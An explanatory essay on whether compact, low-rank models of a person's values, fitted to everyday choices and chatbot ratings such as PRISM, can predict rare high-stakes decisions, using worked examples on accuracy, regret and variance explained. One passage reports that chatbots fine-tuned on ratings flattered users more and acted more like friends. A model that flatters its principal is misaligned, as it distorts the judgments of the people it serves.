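# Whether a model of a person's values that fits everyday choices with a few factors can predict their rare, high-stakes choices

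## The inference and the measures it rests on

A compact value model is a statistical model that describes each person's preferences with a few numbers. Each number is the person's weight on one factor, a pattern of preference that many people share to different degrees. The model predicts what the person will choose from these weights and from how the options score on the same factors. Such models became well known for recommending films, and researchers now use them to adapt language models to individual users. Some of them fit ordinary choices well, but they may not predict the rare choices in which a mistake would harm a person most. This matters to anyone who lets an AI assistant act on the predictions.

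Suppose an assistant has handled Ruth's groceries, travel and calendar for two years. When she checks its picks, she agrees with about nine in ten. Then a buyer makes an offer on the house she inherited from her parents. The offer expires at midnight, Ruth can't be reached on her flight, and she has given the assistant authority to sign. Her past choices suggest that she prefers money in hand to things that need upkeep, so the assistant's model of her values gives "sell" a high probability. But none of those choices resembles this one, and she can sell the house only once. The assistant has to decide how far to trust its prediction about Ruth, who is its principal (the person it acts for).

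This matters because compact models need so little information. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that training a separate model for each user typically takes thousands of comparisons. Their own method assumes that people differ along only a few dimensions, and it needs 10 to 20 questions to place a new user on them. If a few factors do capture a person's values, a short questionnaire would prepare an assistant to help that person buy a house as well as groceries.

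How much an assistant has to learn also depends on the job. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum. At the narrow end, a system learns the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as making an appointment. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Ruth's grocery orders are at the narrow end, and the decision about the house is further toward the ambitious end. A model that worked for both would save much effort.

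### People, options and factors

A compact value model starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each option. Google's *Collaborative filtering*, a lesson for software developers, gives an example with four users and five films. A single scale, from children's films to adult films, explains the preferences of two users but not the other two, so the lesson adds a second scale, from blockbuster to arthouse. The table below has the same layout, with weekend trips in place of films and invented scores. Each score is a person's rating of a trip minus the four people's average rating of it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all five trips have the same average rating, so a person prefers whichever of two trips has the higher score in their row.

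| | Mountain cabin | Lakeside inn | Museum weekend | Beach resort | Music festival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Ruth | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ines | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Omar | −4 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 |

Two factors generate all twenty scores. The first runs from quiet to lively, with the cabin at 2, the lakeside inn at 1, the museum weekend at 0, the resort at −1 and the festival at −2. The second runs from water to museums, with the inn and the resort at 1, the cabin and the festival at 0, and the museum weekend at −2. Ruth's weights are 1 on quiet and −1 on water. Her score for a trip is the sum of each weight multiplied by the trip's position on that factor. The museum weekend therefore scores 1 × 0 + (−1) × (−2) = 2, and the lakeside inn scores 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

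The number of factors a model uses is its rank, which here is two. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as P = WR, where P is the full table of people by options, W holds each person's weights, and R holds each option's position on the factors. For four people and five trips, W and R together hold almost as many numbers as P, but for 1,000 people, 10,000 options and five factors, they hold 55,000 instead of ten million. Nobody has to name the factors in advance. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), a standard account of the method, describes film models with some 20 to 100 factors, all inferred from the pattern of ratings. Some of those factors have an obvious meaning, such as comedy versus drama, while others have none that a person could state. In a low-rank reward model, the version for language models,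 the options are possible answers to prompts. There are too many to list, so a neural network computes each answer's position from its text.

Real tables never reduce exactly to a few factors, so the analyst truncates, keeping the factors that explain most of the variance and dropping the rest. The quiet factor explains more of the variance in the trips table. If the analyst keeps only that factor, Ruth's row changes as follows.

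| Ruth | Mountain cabin | Lakeside inn | Museum weekend | Beach resort | Music festival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her scores | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| One-factor prediction | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Residual | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The residual is the prediction minus the data. Statisticians call the factors found in this way principal components. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) state in *Principal component analysis* that, among all tables of a given rank, the one built from the leading components has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. Truncation therefore gives the one-factor table closest to the trips data, as measured by squared differences.

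### Two measures of fit

Variance explained is the share of the squared variation in the data that the model reproduces. The squares of the twenty trip scores add up to 124. The quiet factor alone reproduces 100 and leaves 24 in the residuals, so it explains about 81% of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, if subjective, point at which to stop adding components, and an analyst using that cutoff would stop at one factor here. The share can be higher in real data. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, two components account for more than 95% of the variation.

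Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions a model makes on choices that weren't used to fit it. For choices between two options, a prediction is correct when the model gives the higher score to the option the person preferred, so random guessing would be right half the time on average.

The choices have to be held out because a flexible model can memorise the ones it was trained on. Koren and colleagues want their system to predict film ratings it has not seen, so they penalise large weights to discourage overfitting to the ratings it learns from. Accuracy can be much higher on training choices than on held-out ones. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, after learning that a bug had affected the accuracies first published for it. The refitted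 model was 99.5% accurate on its training pairs and about 61% accurate on the held-out ones.

In the trips table, there are 36 pairs in which a person prefers one trip to the other, and the one-factor model puts 32 of them (89%) in the right order. This is accuracy on the data used to fit the model; a held-out figure would require hiding some pairs before fitting. The same model explains 81% of the variance. Variance explained is calculated from squared points, so large scores dominate it, while accuracy counts every pair equally, however strong the preference.

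### From scores to choices

An assistant seldom sees scores. It sees that Ruth picked one thing over another, and it has to work back from there. Most compact models do this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. To fit the model, the computer looks for the weights and positions that make the observed choices most probable. For a new user, it can keep the positions fixed and estimate only that person's few weights.

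The one-factor model scores the lakeside inn one point above the museum weekend for Ruth, so it gives a 73% probability that she will pick the inn. On her full scores, which include the dropped factor, the museum weekend leads by two points, and the probability that she picks the inn is 12%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *PAL* that the Bradley–Terry model assumes every option has a true score, the scores put the options in one true order, and any choice against this order is noise. This is implausible for a whole population, because people who disagree are not simply making errors. Personal weights are meant to fix this by giving each person their own order. In the model, noise also shrinks as the difference in scores grows, so people waver between two similar trips but hardly ever between a trip they love and one they hate.

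### Stake and regret

Neither measure of fit accounts for the stake of a choice, which is how much worse the wrong option is than the right one by the principal's own values. Ruth's stake is four points when she chooses between the cabin and the festival, and two when she chooses between the inn and the museum weekend.

Regret is the value lost by acting on the model's choice instead of the principal's. The term comes from research on decisions based on predicted quantities, such as choosing a route from a traffic forecast. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on that research, defines the loss as the true cost of the decision made on the prediction, minus the true cost of the decision one would make with full knowledge. The loss is never negative and is zero exactly when the choice is the best one available, as *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization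 Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) notes.

In a choice between two options, regret is zero if the model picks correctly and equals the stake if it picks wrongly. The one-factor model picks the cabin over the festival for Ruth, and she loses nothing; it picks the inn over the museum weekend, and she loses two points. Expected regret in a single choice is therefore the chance of a mistake multiplied by the stake. Held-out accuracy measures the average chance of a mistake but not the stake, so buying the wrong brand of coffee and wrongly selling a house each count as one error.

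### The argument for trusting the model

The case for letting the assistant sign can now be put in four steps.

1. A few factors fit people's everyday choices well.
2. So the factors leave little about people's preferences unexplained.
3. So the model's predictions are accurate in general.
4. So its predictions are accurate in rare, high-stakes choices, and an assistant can act on them there.

This inference is reasonable, and most people who rely on a fitted model make roughly the same one. Step 1 rests on evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, found diminishing returns beyond six base functions, their name for factors, when they had 40 answers from each user. In step 2, if the factors explain 95% of the variance, the remaining 5% seems too little to contain anything important. Step 3 relies on the model's predictions of held-out choices. The model cannot have memorised these answers,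 so if it predicts them, it has presumably captured something about the person.

Step 4 treats the house as one more choice, and the Bradley–Terry model gives some support for doing so. If the house matters a great deal to Ruth, the difference between her scores for selling and keeping it should be large, and people's choices are least noisy when the difference is large. By that reasoning, her decision about the house should be easier to predict than her choice of yoghurt, provided the model has her scores roughly right.

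The argument can break in three places.

One is the measure of fit, on which steps 2 and 3 depend. Liu gives an example of how a good fit can mislead. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather, summed up in a number x. The driver should switch roads at about x = 1, but would switch at about x = 4 if guided by the line that best fits the cost data. Another line explains much less of the variance and fits visibly worse, but it puts the switch in the right place and leads to near-optimal decisions. In problems where costs enter linearly, however, reducing squared error can go together with reducing expected regret, as *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) points out. For a compact value model, one has to find out whether high-stakes choices depend on what the model fails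 to explain.

The range of cases sampled also limits what the accuracy measure shows. Held-out choices usually come from the same pool as the choices used for fitting. If the pool is two years of groceries, flights and meetings, then "accurate in general" means accurate for those kinds of choice, and step 4 extends the claim to a kind that the pool does not contain. The model's output may not show that the choice is of a new kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods because they store a user's weights as a single point, without recording how uncertain the estimate is. Such a model would report its probability for "sell" with the same apparent confidence as its probability for a brand of coffee.

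The last is the stability of the preferences themselves, since all four steps suppose that Ruth brings one set of weights to every choice. Koren and colleagues had already found this too simple for films. A fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later, so they let each user's weights change with time. Such slow drift is fairly easy to model, given enough recent choices. A harder problem is that some preferences may be constructed, meaning that a person forms them while choosing, so they depend on how and when someone asks. Ruth may have no settled view about selling her parents' house until she sits down to decide, in which case her two years of choices cannot contain the answer the assistant is looking for.

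## Reading the evidence that a few factors fit everyday preferences

Step 1 of the argument for letting the assistant sign is that a few factors fit people's everyday choices well. For language models, much of the evidence comes from people rating chatbot answers, and the two most important datasets are PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM contains ratings given by 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each participant wrote a prompt, read answers from up to four chatbots and rated each one on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some conversations were about anything the participant liked, some about their values, and some about a topic that divides their community. Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries.

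A researcher can fit either dataset with one model for everyone (a pooled model) or with a model that has separate weights for each person. The difference in held-out accuracy measures how much the personal weights improve prediction.

### How LoRe learns a person's weights

LoRe, the low-rank method that writes the table of preferences as P = WR, works in four steps.

1. A pretrained reward model, which is a network that scores chatbot answers by how much people tend to like them, turns each answer and its prompt into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding, e(x, y). This network stays fixed.
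2. A matrix A turns the embedding into a handful of scores, one for each factor: R(x, y) = A e(x, y). Bose and colleagues call the factors basis reward functions.
3. Each person i has a weight on each factor. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The person's score for an answer is w(i) · R(x, y), calculated as in the trips table.
4. The computer fits A and everyone's weights together to the observed choices, using the Bradley–Terry model.

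With LoRe's scores put in, the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers y and y′ to the prompt x becomes:

P(i prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(i) · (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))))

For a new user, the computer fits only the weights. Suppose there are two factors, detail and warmth. One answer scores 3 on detail and 1 on warmth, and another scores 1 on detail and 4 on warmth. If Ruth's weight on detail is p, her weight on warmth is 1 − p, and the first answer leads by 5p − 3 points, so she should prefer it if p is above 0.6. If she picks the second answer, the estimate of p moves down, and a few more comparisons narrow it. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 factors and chose the number by its accuracy on validation data.

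The other two methods vary this scheme. For each new question, Shenfeld and colleagues show the user the pair of answers whose predicted difference in score is most uncertain, given the user's earlier choices. In PAL, Chen and colleagues describe each person as a blend of a few prototype users. They also prove that, with enough people in the training data, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes and not with the size of the embedding, so a short questionnaire can be enough if there are few prototypes.

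### What the three methods achieved

The table gives held-out accuracies for LoRe and PAL next to those of a model that treats everyone alike.

| Method and data | Where the preferences came from | One model for everyone | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | Simulated users, very diverse | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | Simulated users, less diverse | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 40 human labellers | 63.7% | 66.5% |
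| LoRe, PRISM | 1,286 participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| PAL, Reddit summaries | Labels set by summary length | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| PAL, tinted images | Two groups with opposite colour tastes, added by the researchers | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| PAL, Pick-a-Pic images | Human users | 68.0% | 70.0% |

The highest accuracies are all in rows where researchers built the preferences themselves. Bose and colleagues made each simulated user by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, so no user could need more than ten factors. In PAL's version of the Reddit data, a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Two prototypes were enough there, and the model reached 91.6% accuracy on new users after ten comparisons from each. These results show that the methods can find a few factors when only a few exist, but they are little evidence of how many factors real people need.

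With human preferences, the gains are mostly two or three points, and PAL did slightly worse than the best pooled model on an older test set of Pick-a-Pic images. Chen and colleagues also note that a model with a single prototype, and so no personal part, could beat earlier methods on existing datasets. They suspect this is because of how researchers collected the data. Labellers often work from strict rubrics, and those who follow a rubric report its criteria rather than their own preferences. A low rank in such data may therefore result from the instructions.

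In a different kind of test, Shenfeld and colleagues adapted GPT-4o's answers to each real user, and the adapted answers beat the default ones 67% of the time. That is a useful improvement, but some of it might come from changes that nearly everyone would like. A pooled model trained on the same ratings would be a better control than GPT-4o's default answers.

### The bug behind LoRe's result on PRISM

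The most impressive result for real people was on PRISM, where LoRe beat the pooled model by 8.5 points overall and by ten points for new users. It used fewer than four comparisons from each new user.

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored the answer a person chose as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them did not expose the problem. With the formatting corrected, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from.

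Eldagla and colleagues' evidence that the bug also affected the published figures is private correspondence with LoRe's authors. The size of the effect is unclear, because the uncorrected code gave 98% while the published figure was 71%. PRISM is the only dataset the two papers share, so the rerun doesn't settle whether the bug affected LoRe's results on other datasets. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the 71% figure.

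### Separating what people share from what is personal

Reward Basis Decomposition is the method Eldagla and colleagues built to measure the personal part directly. It keeps LoRe's factors but writes each person's weights as a sum:

w(i) = w̄ + δ(i)

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ(i) is person i's departure from it. The computer fits both together, penalizing the size of each to limit overfitting. Setting every δ(i) to zero leaves a pooled model, and the drop in held-out accuracy measures how much the personal part improved the predictions.

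On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons per user, the full model was about 67% accurate. The pretrained reward model was 64% accurate and the corrected LoRe about 61%. Removing the personal part from the full model changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. The personal part brought no reliable gain on PRISM either.

Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty, and also removed it, to check whether it had suppressed the personal part. Neither change made a difference, and neither did restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. They also fitted the shared part on 140 users and then learned only δ for 60 others, which is the case that matters most for a new assistant.

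| Comparisons from each new user | Shared part only | With personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The drops are about the size of their margins of error, so the safest reading is that asking these users questions didn't help.

A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same null result, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, they invented 60 users whose tastes conflicted on 37% of the distinct pairs of answers. A single shared direction was 52% accurate, while each user's own fitted direction was 91% accurate. In the second, they planted a preference in the real PRISM embeddings, with half of the users wanting more of some quality and half wanting less. Held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find a strong personal preference with as little data per person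 as PRISM offers. It might still miss a weak one, or one that the embedding doesn't encode in a form the method can use. Even among the invented users, it matched only about half to their own direction rather than someone else's.

The first control also shows that rank depends partly on the model, not only on the people being modelled. With one factor, LoRe was at chance on the invented users, because its weights can't be negative and so it can't describe someone who dislikes what another person likes. Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with one factor, while LoRe needed two to do as well. A claim that two factors suffice is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what weights the model allows.

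### Two more tests on PRISM participants

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) starts with a pooled model that orders 65.8% of held-out PRISM pairs correctly, then adds one kind of personal information at a time.

| Addition to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Written requests from the person's other conversations, such as for shorter answers | +0.13 |
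| The person's liking for particular chatbots | +0.13 |
| Weights on features such as length, fitted to that person | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, matched to features of the answers | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

The written requests were the only personal addition whose 95% interval lay entirely above zero, and with a dozen comparisons one such result could be luck. The row with personally fitted weights is the closest to a compact value model. Those weights did not improve the ordering of answers, but they slightly reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings. Whether personalisation appears to have worked therefore depends on whether it is judged by accuracy or by squared error.

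Both of these studies reanalysed old ratings, but Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and had each of them talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a generic model. Another was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. A third was fine-tuned on the same ratings with a personal component for each user. That component is a weighted combination of shared parts, so it is a compact value model inside a chatbot. The fourth received a written description of the user.

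After seeing one answer from each model, participants picked the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the generic model 22.0% and the one with the written description 17.7%. Most of the personalised model's advantage over the generic one therefore came from training on other people's ratings. The gap between the personalised and pooled models was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. After full conversations, how often each came first did not differ significantly, but participants rated the personalised model a significant 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale.

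This is the best evidence that the personal part has an effect, since the participants were real, the test was blind and the ratings were new. The effect is small. The result also casts doubt on the 67% win rate that Shenfeld and colleagues found against a default model, because here a pooled model beat the generic one by almost as much as the personalised model did.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order. But when GPT-4o read a participant's conversations, it picked that person's favourite correctly only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. High accuracy on simulated users is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on individual people.

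### What an accuracy of two thirds means

The better results on human chat ratings are close to two-thirds accuracy. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model with 7 billion parameters was 64.0% accurate on PRISM participants outside its training data, about three percentage points better than a version with half a billion.

Such an accuracy corresponds to a low share of variance explained. If predicted and actual ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the model explains r² of the variance and puts this share of pairs in the right order:

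accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An accuracy of 67% then corresponds to about 26% of the variance. A model that explained 95% would order about 93% of pairs correctly. The assumption of normality is crude, but the PRISM data roughly agree with the 26% estimate. In the analysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, the identity of the chatbot, the answer's position on the screen and twelve features of its text together explained 25.6% of the variation in a person's ratings within a conversation. About three quarters of the variation is unexplained, so these datasets give no support to step 2 of the argument, in which the factors leave little unexplained.

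Part of the remainder is noise that no model could predict. Kirk and colleagues asked participants both to rate and to rank the same four conversations. The ratings and rankings had the same favourite only 68.8% of the time and put nearly four in five pairs in the same order. This suggests that even a perfect model of a person would score well below 100%, though these figures aren't a strict ceiling for the other studies, which used different tasks. An accuracy of two thirds is therefore better than it first appears, but the models may still have missed some preferences.

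The meaning of explained variance also depends on which scores are analyzed. The scores in the trips table were differences from each trip's average rating, so its factors could only describe how people differ. A model of chatbot ratings has to predict the ratings themselves, including whatever everyone agrees on.

Suppose the list also included a trip with a leaking tent, which all four people rate 12 points below the average of the other trips. A model that contains only the fact that the tent trip is worse than the others, and no information about anybody's taste, would explain 480 of the 604 units of squared variation in the ratings, or 79%. It would get all 20 comparisons with the tent trip right and, by guessing, half of the other 36, for an accuracy of 68%. This one-factor model fits about as well as the chat models do, but it is no help in choosing among the other trips for Ruth.

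Something similar seems to happen in PRISM. Which chatbot wrote the answer and where the answer appeared explained 19.5% of the variation, and adding the text features explained only about six percentage points more. Most of the explained variation came from some chatbots giving better answers than others.

### Simple values, or ratings with little information about the person

A low rank could mean that people's values are simple enough for a few shared factors to capture nearly all of them, or that chat ratings contain too little recoverable information about each person to identify other factors.

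Several results from Eldagla and colleagues favour the first explanation, at least for chatbot answers. One factor predicted held-out choices on Community Alignment as well as twenty did. They also split the users into two groups and fitted a shared direction to each. The first group's direction predicted the second group's choices almost exactly as well as the second group's own direction did. Finally, the users with the most data gained no more from personal weights than the rest, which is hard to explain if the only problem is too few comparisons.

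The second explanation has more direct support on PRISM. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people differ stably in what they reward, most clearly in how much they care about length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, so someone one standard deviation below the average hardly cares about length (0.06). But when they estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlations were just as low when they simulated people who did differ by the estimated amounts and had as few conversations as the PRISM participants, a median of six. We should therefore expect a null result for personal weights on PRISM even if people differ.

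Participants' written requests support the same conclusion. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. A handful of ratings could not reveal this real difference between individuals, but a sentence from the user did.

A personal model can also fail to improve accuracy because the gain from fitting individual differences is offset by the error in estimating them from limited data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off for a linear model of the same kind. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a pooled model gives 49% of them the wrong answer, while a model fitted to each person could satisfy everyone. If everyone agrees, fitting each person separately gains nothing, and the more flexible model may need more data to reach the same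 accuracy. A difference of about zero between the personal and pooled models could therefore reflect either near-total agreement or real disagreement that is too hard to estimate for the personal model to benefit.

In PRISM, differences between people are hard to separate from differences between prompts, because participants wrote their own prompts. Two people rarely judged the same pair of answers, so the data contain few direct disagreements. The prompts also carry information about the people who wrote them. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which kinds of question. If people who ask about religion tend to want a different style of answer from people who ask about code, the pooled model's accuracy will partly reflect that difference between people.

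On balance, the ratings in PRISM look uninformative about individuals, and Community Alignment gives some reason to think that people also want much the same from a chatbot. Which explanation is right matters less for Ruth's assistant than it might seem. If people want much the same, the model has learned what they have in common when they judge chatbot answers, and that may not extend to houses. If the ratings are uninformative about individuals, the model has learned little about Ruth in particular.

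### Which prompts the ratings cover

Even the shared part depends on the questions people were answering. Eldagla and colleagues used the shared direction they had fitted on PRISM to predict choices in Community Alignment. It was 59.8% accurate, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model and 70.5% for a direction fitted on Community Alignment itself. Length, for example, had the strongest association with ratings among the text features that Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured in PRISM, but in Community Alignment, always predicting that people prefer the longer answer would be right 50.8% of the time. This may be because the chatbots in PRISM had instructions to stay under 50 words, so a longer answer was often just a more complete one.

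There is some evidence in the other direction. One of the four topics in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, emotional wellbeing, did not appear in the original PRISM data, and the fine-tuned models still outperformed the generic one on it. However, participants were still judging a chatbot's replies, so this was a new topic within a familiar task.

What people reward in that task may also differ from what they value on reflection. In the same experiment, the fine-tuned models flattered users more and acted more like friends, and participants tended to rate both traits highly. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. A model with few factors that fits such ratings well may partly reflect a preference for agreement, and an assistant that has learned that preference is poorly suited to making decisions that the person it acts for might regret.

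The stakes were small too. Participants stated the most they would hypothetically pay for each chatbot. On average, they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised chatbot than for the generic one, and 10 cents more than for the pooled one.

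## Calculating when a good average fit carries over to high stakes

Under some assumptions, a model with a good average fit is most reliable for the highest-stakes choices. So the fact that the chat ratings come from choices worth cents doesn't by itself show that a model fitted to them would fail to predict someone's choice of house.

### When mistakes fall on choices that hardly matter

Suppose the principal faces many choices between two options. In each choice, D is the true difference between the options by the principal's own values, and P is the difference the model predicts. D and P are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve, here centred on zero, and the points in a plot of one against the other scatter evenly around a straight line. Both are measured in standard deviations, and their correlation r is 0.9. The model then explains r², or 81%, of the variance in D, the same share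 as the one-factor model of the weekend trips.

Under these assumptions, the prediction is a fixed fraction of the truth plus noise:

P = rD + √(1 − r²) · Z

Here Z is a standard normal variable that is independent of D. The model picks the right option when P has the same sign as D. If the stake is d, this happens with probability

P(right | stake d) = Φ(r · d / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For r = 0.9 this is Φ(2.06d). The table also shows r = 0.51, the correlation that corresponds to the chat models' accuracy of about two thirds.

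| Stake (standard deviations) | Right option, r = 0.9 | Right option, r = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 62% |
| 1 | 98% | 72% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 88% |
| 3 | over 99.9999% | 96% |

As the stake grows, the signal rd grows with it and the noise stays the same size. Even the weaker model is right 96% of the time at a stake of three standard deviations. The noise here is the model's error about Ruth, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model, which gave a similar reason for optimism, it was her own wavering.

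Regret per choice can be calculated in the same way. It equals |D| when the signs of D and P differ and zero when they agree, which is the same as (|D| − sign(P) · D) / 2. The average of |D| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. For a given prediction P, the expected true difference is rP, so the average of sign(P) · D is r√(2/π). Therefore:

expected regret = ½ · (1 − r) · √(2/π)

A model that guesses at random has r = 0 and loses half the average stake. A model with r = 0.9 has an expected regret of 0.04 standard deviations per choice. It is wrong in 14% of choices but loses only 5% of the value at stake, because most of its mistakes are in choices between options of nearly equal value.

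An assistant can't observe the true stake, only the difference it predicts between the options. The calculation is symmetrical, so a large predicted difference also means a low chance of error. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same preference data and uses their average predicted difference to measure preference strength. The stronger the predicted preference, the more often it agreed with GPT-4's labels. This supports the favourable case for chatbot answers, though the labels came from GPT-4 and the answers were of a familiar kind.

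### Errors that grow with the stake

The favourable result depends on the noise being the same size at every stake. In a compact value model, the noise may grow with the stakes, because an error in a person's weights is multiplied by the amounts they apply to.

Suppose Ruth values an hour of her time at $30, but the model's estimate is $20. A cheaper flight would save her $50 and take two hours longer. The model recommends it, but taking it would leave her $10 worse off. A new job would pay $50,000 more over a few years and take 2,000 more hours. The model recommends that too, but taking it would leave her $10,000 worse off. The stakes are a thousand times larger for the job, but the model's error grows in the same proportion, so its recommendation is no more likely to be right.

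If all errors grew in proportion to the stake, the chance of a mistake would be the same for every choice. A model with the same overall accuracy as before, 86%, would then lose 14% of the value at stake instead of 5%. The two models would have the same accuracy but differ in variance explained, which would be about 53% for the second model and 81% for the first. Calculating variance explained, however, requires measurements of the true differences in value.

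### A consideration that everyday choices leave out

The model can do worse still if the rare choice involves something that never came up before. Suppose it puts selling Ruth's house three points ahead of keeping it, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a 95% probability that she would sell. The model correctly captures how she feels about money and upkeep, but it omits that the house was her parents'. That adds ten points to keeping it, which puts keeping seven points ahead. The stake is large because of the consideration the model omits, so a large stake is no longer a reason to expect a correct prediction.

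How much accuracy the model loses depends on how much the new consideration matters. Suppose that, across many such decisions, the new consideration is independent of the everyday ones and has three times their combined standard deviation. Even a model that captures the everyday part perfectly then has a correlation of only 0.32 with the true difference between the options, and it picks the right option 60% of the time. As the new consideration comes to dominate, accuracy falls towards 50%.

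It can also fall below that. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part that happened to be correlated with it in the training data. If that correlation doesn't hold when the system is in use, optimising the reward can favour options that score well only on the spurious part. In an example in the appendix, training on a reward that had looked predictive lowers the rate at which people accept the answers. In Ruth's case, the things that needed upkeep might always have been things she didn't care about. A model that learned to avoid upkeep would then be right about a bread machine but wrong about her parents' house.

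The model's confidence also may not fall when important information is missing. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers for software to act on. In one task, models assigned a priority to a support ticket under a stated rule. When the researchers removed the line giving the customer's tier, two priority levels fitted equally well, so a well-calibrated model should have divided its probability between them. The commercial model that was most accurate on the full tickets still put an average of 89% on its most probable level. A family of open models did divide the probability, with 28% to 51% on the most probable level. This overconfidence is therefore avoidable, but a user would have to test for it.

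### Ten choices in ten thousand

An accuracy figure may be a poor guide to such failures. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 choices for its principal, 9,990 with a stake of 1 and ten with a stake of 1,000. The model is right on 95% of the ordinary choices and half of the rare ones.

The ordinary mistakes cost about 500 in total, and the five rare mistakes cost 5,000. The table compares this model with two improved versions.

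| Model | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of ordinary choices and half of the rare ones | 94.955% | 5,499.5 |
| Rare choices all corrected | 95.005% | 499.5 |
| Ordinary choices all corrected | 99.95% | 5,000 |

Correcting the model's errors on the rare choices removes 91% of the loss but raises accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, while correcting its errors on every ordinary choice removes 9% of the loss and raises accuracy by five points. A developer who chose between the two corrected models by accuracy would therefore pick the one with ten times the loss. In a held-out test of 10,000 choices, accuracy varies by about 0.2 points by chance, so the improvement from correcting the rare choices would be too small to detect reliably.

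The conclusion depends on the assumption that the model gets half of the rare choices right. If the jointly normal case held instead, the model would get practically all ten right, and the loss would be about 500. An overall accuracy of 95% is compatible with either outcome.

Sharma and colleagues report the cost per 10,000 decisions alongside accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). These measures can disagree. When errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, software that weighted the commercial model's probabilities by those costs sometimes did worse than software that took the model's top answer. The model was systematically underconfident on this task, which may have led the cost-weighted software to choose the safer option too often.

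### How stakes disappear from the data

Rare, large stakes can have a large effect on average fit when it is measured by squared error, but not when it is measured by accuracy. If choices with stake s occur with frequency p, and the true difference is as likely to favour either option, these choices add p · s² to the variance of the true differences. In the example, the rare choices add 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000, and the ordinary ones add about 1.

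| Measure | Weight of an ordinary choice | Weight of a rare choice | Share of total weight on the ten rare choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Regret | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Squared error | 1 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

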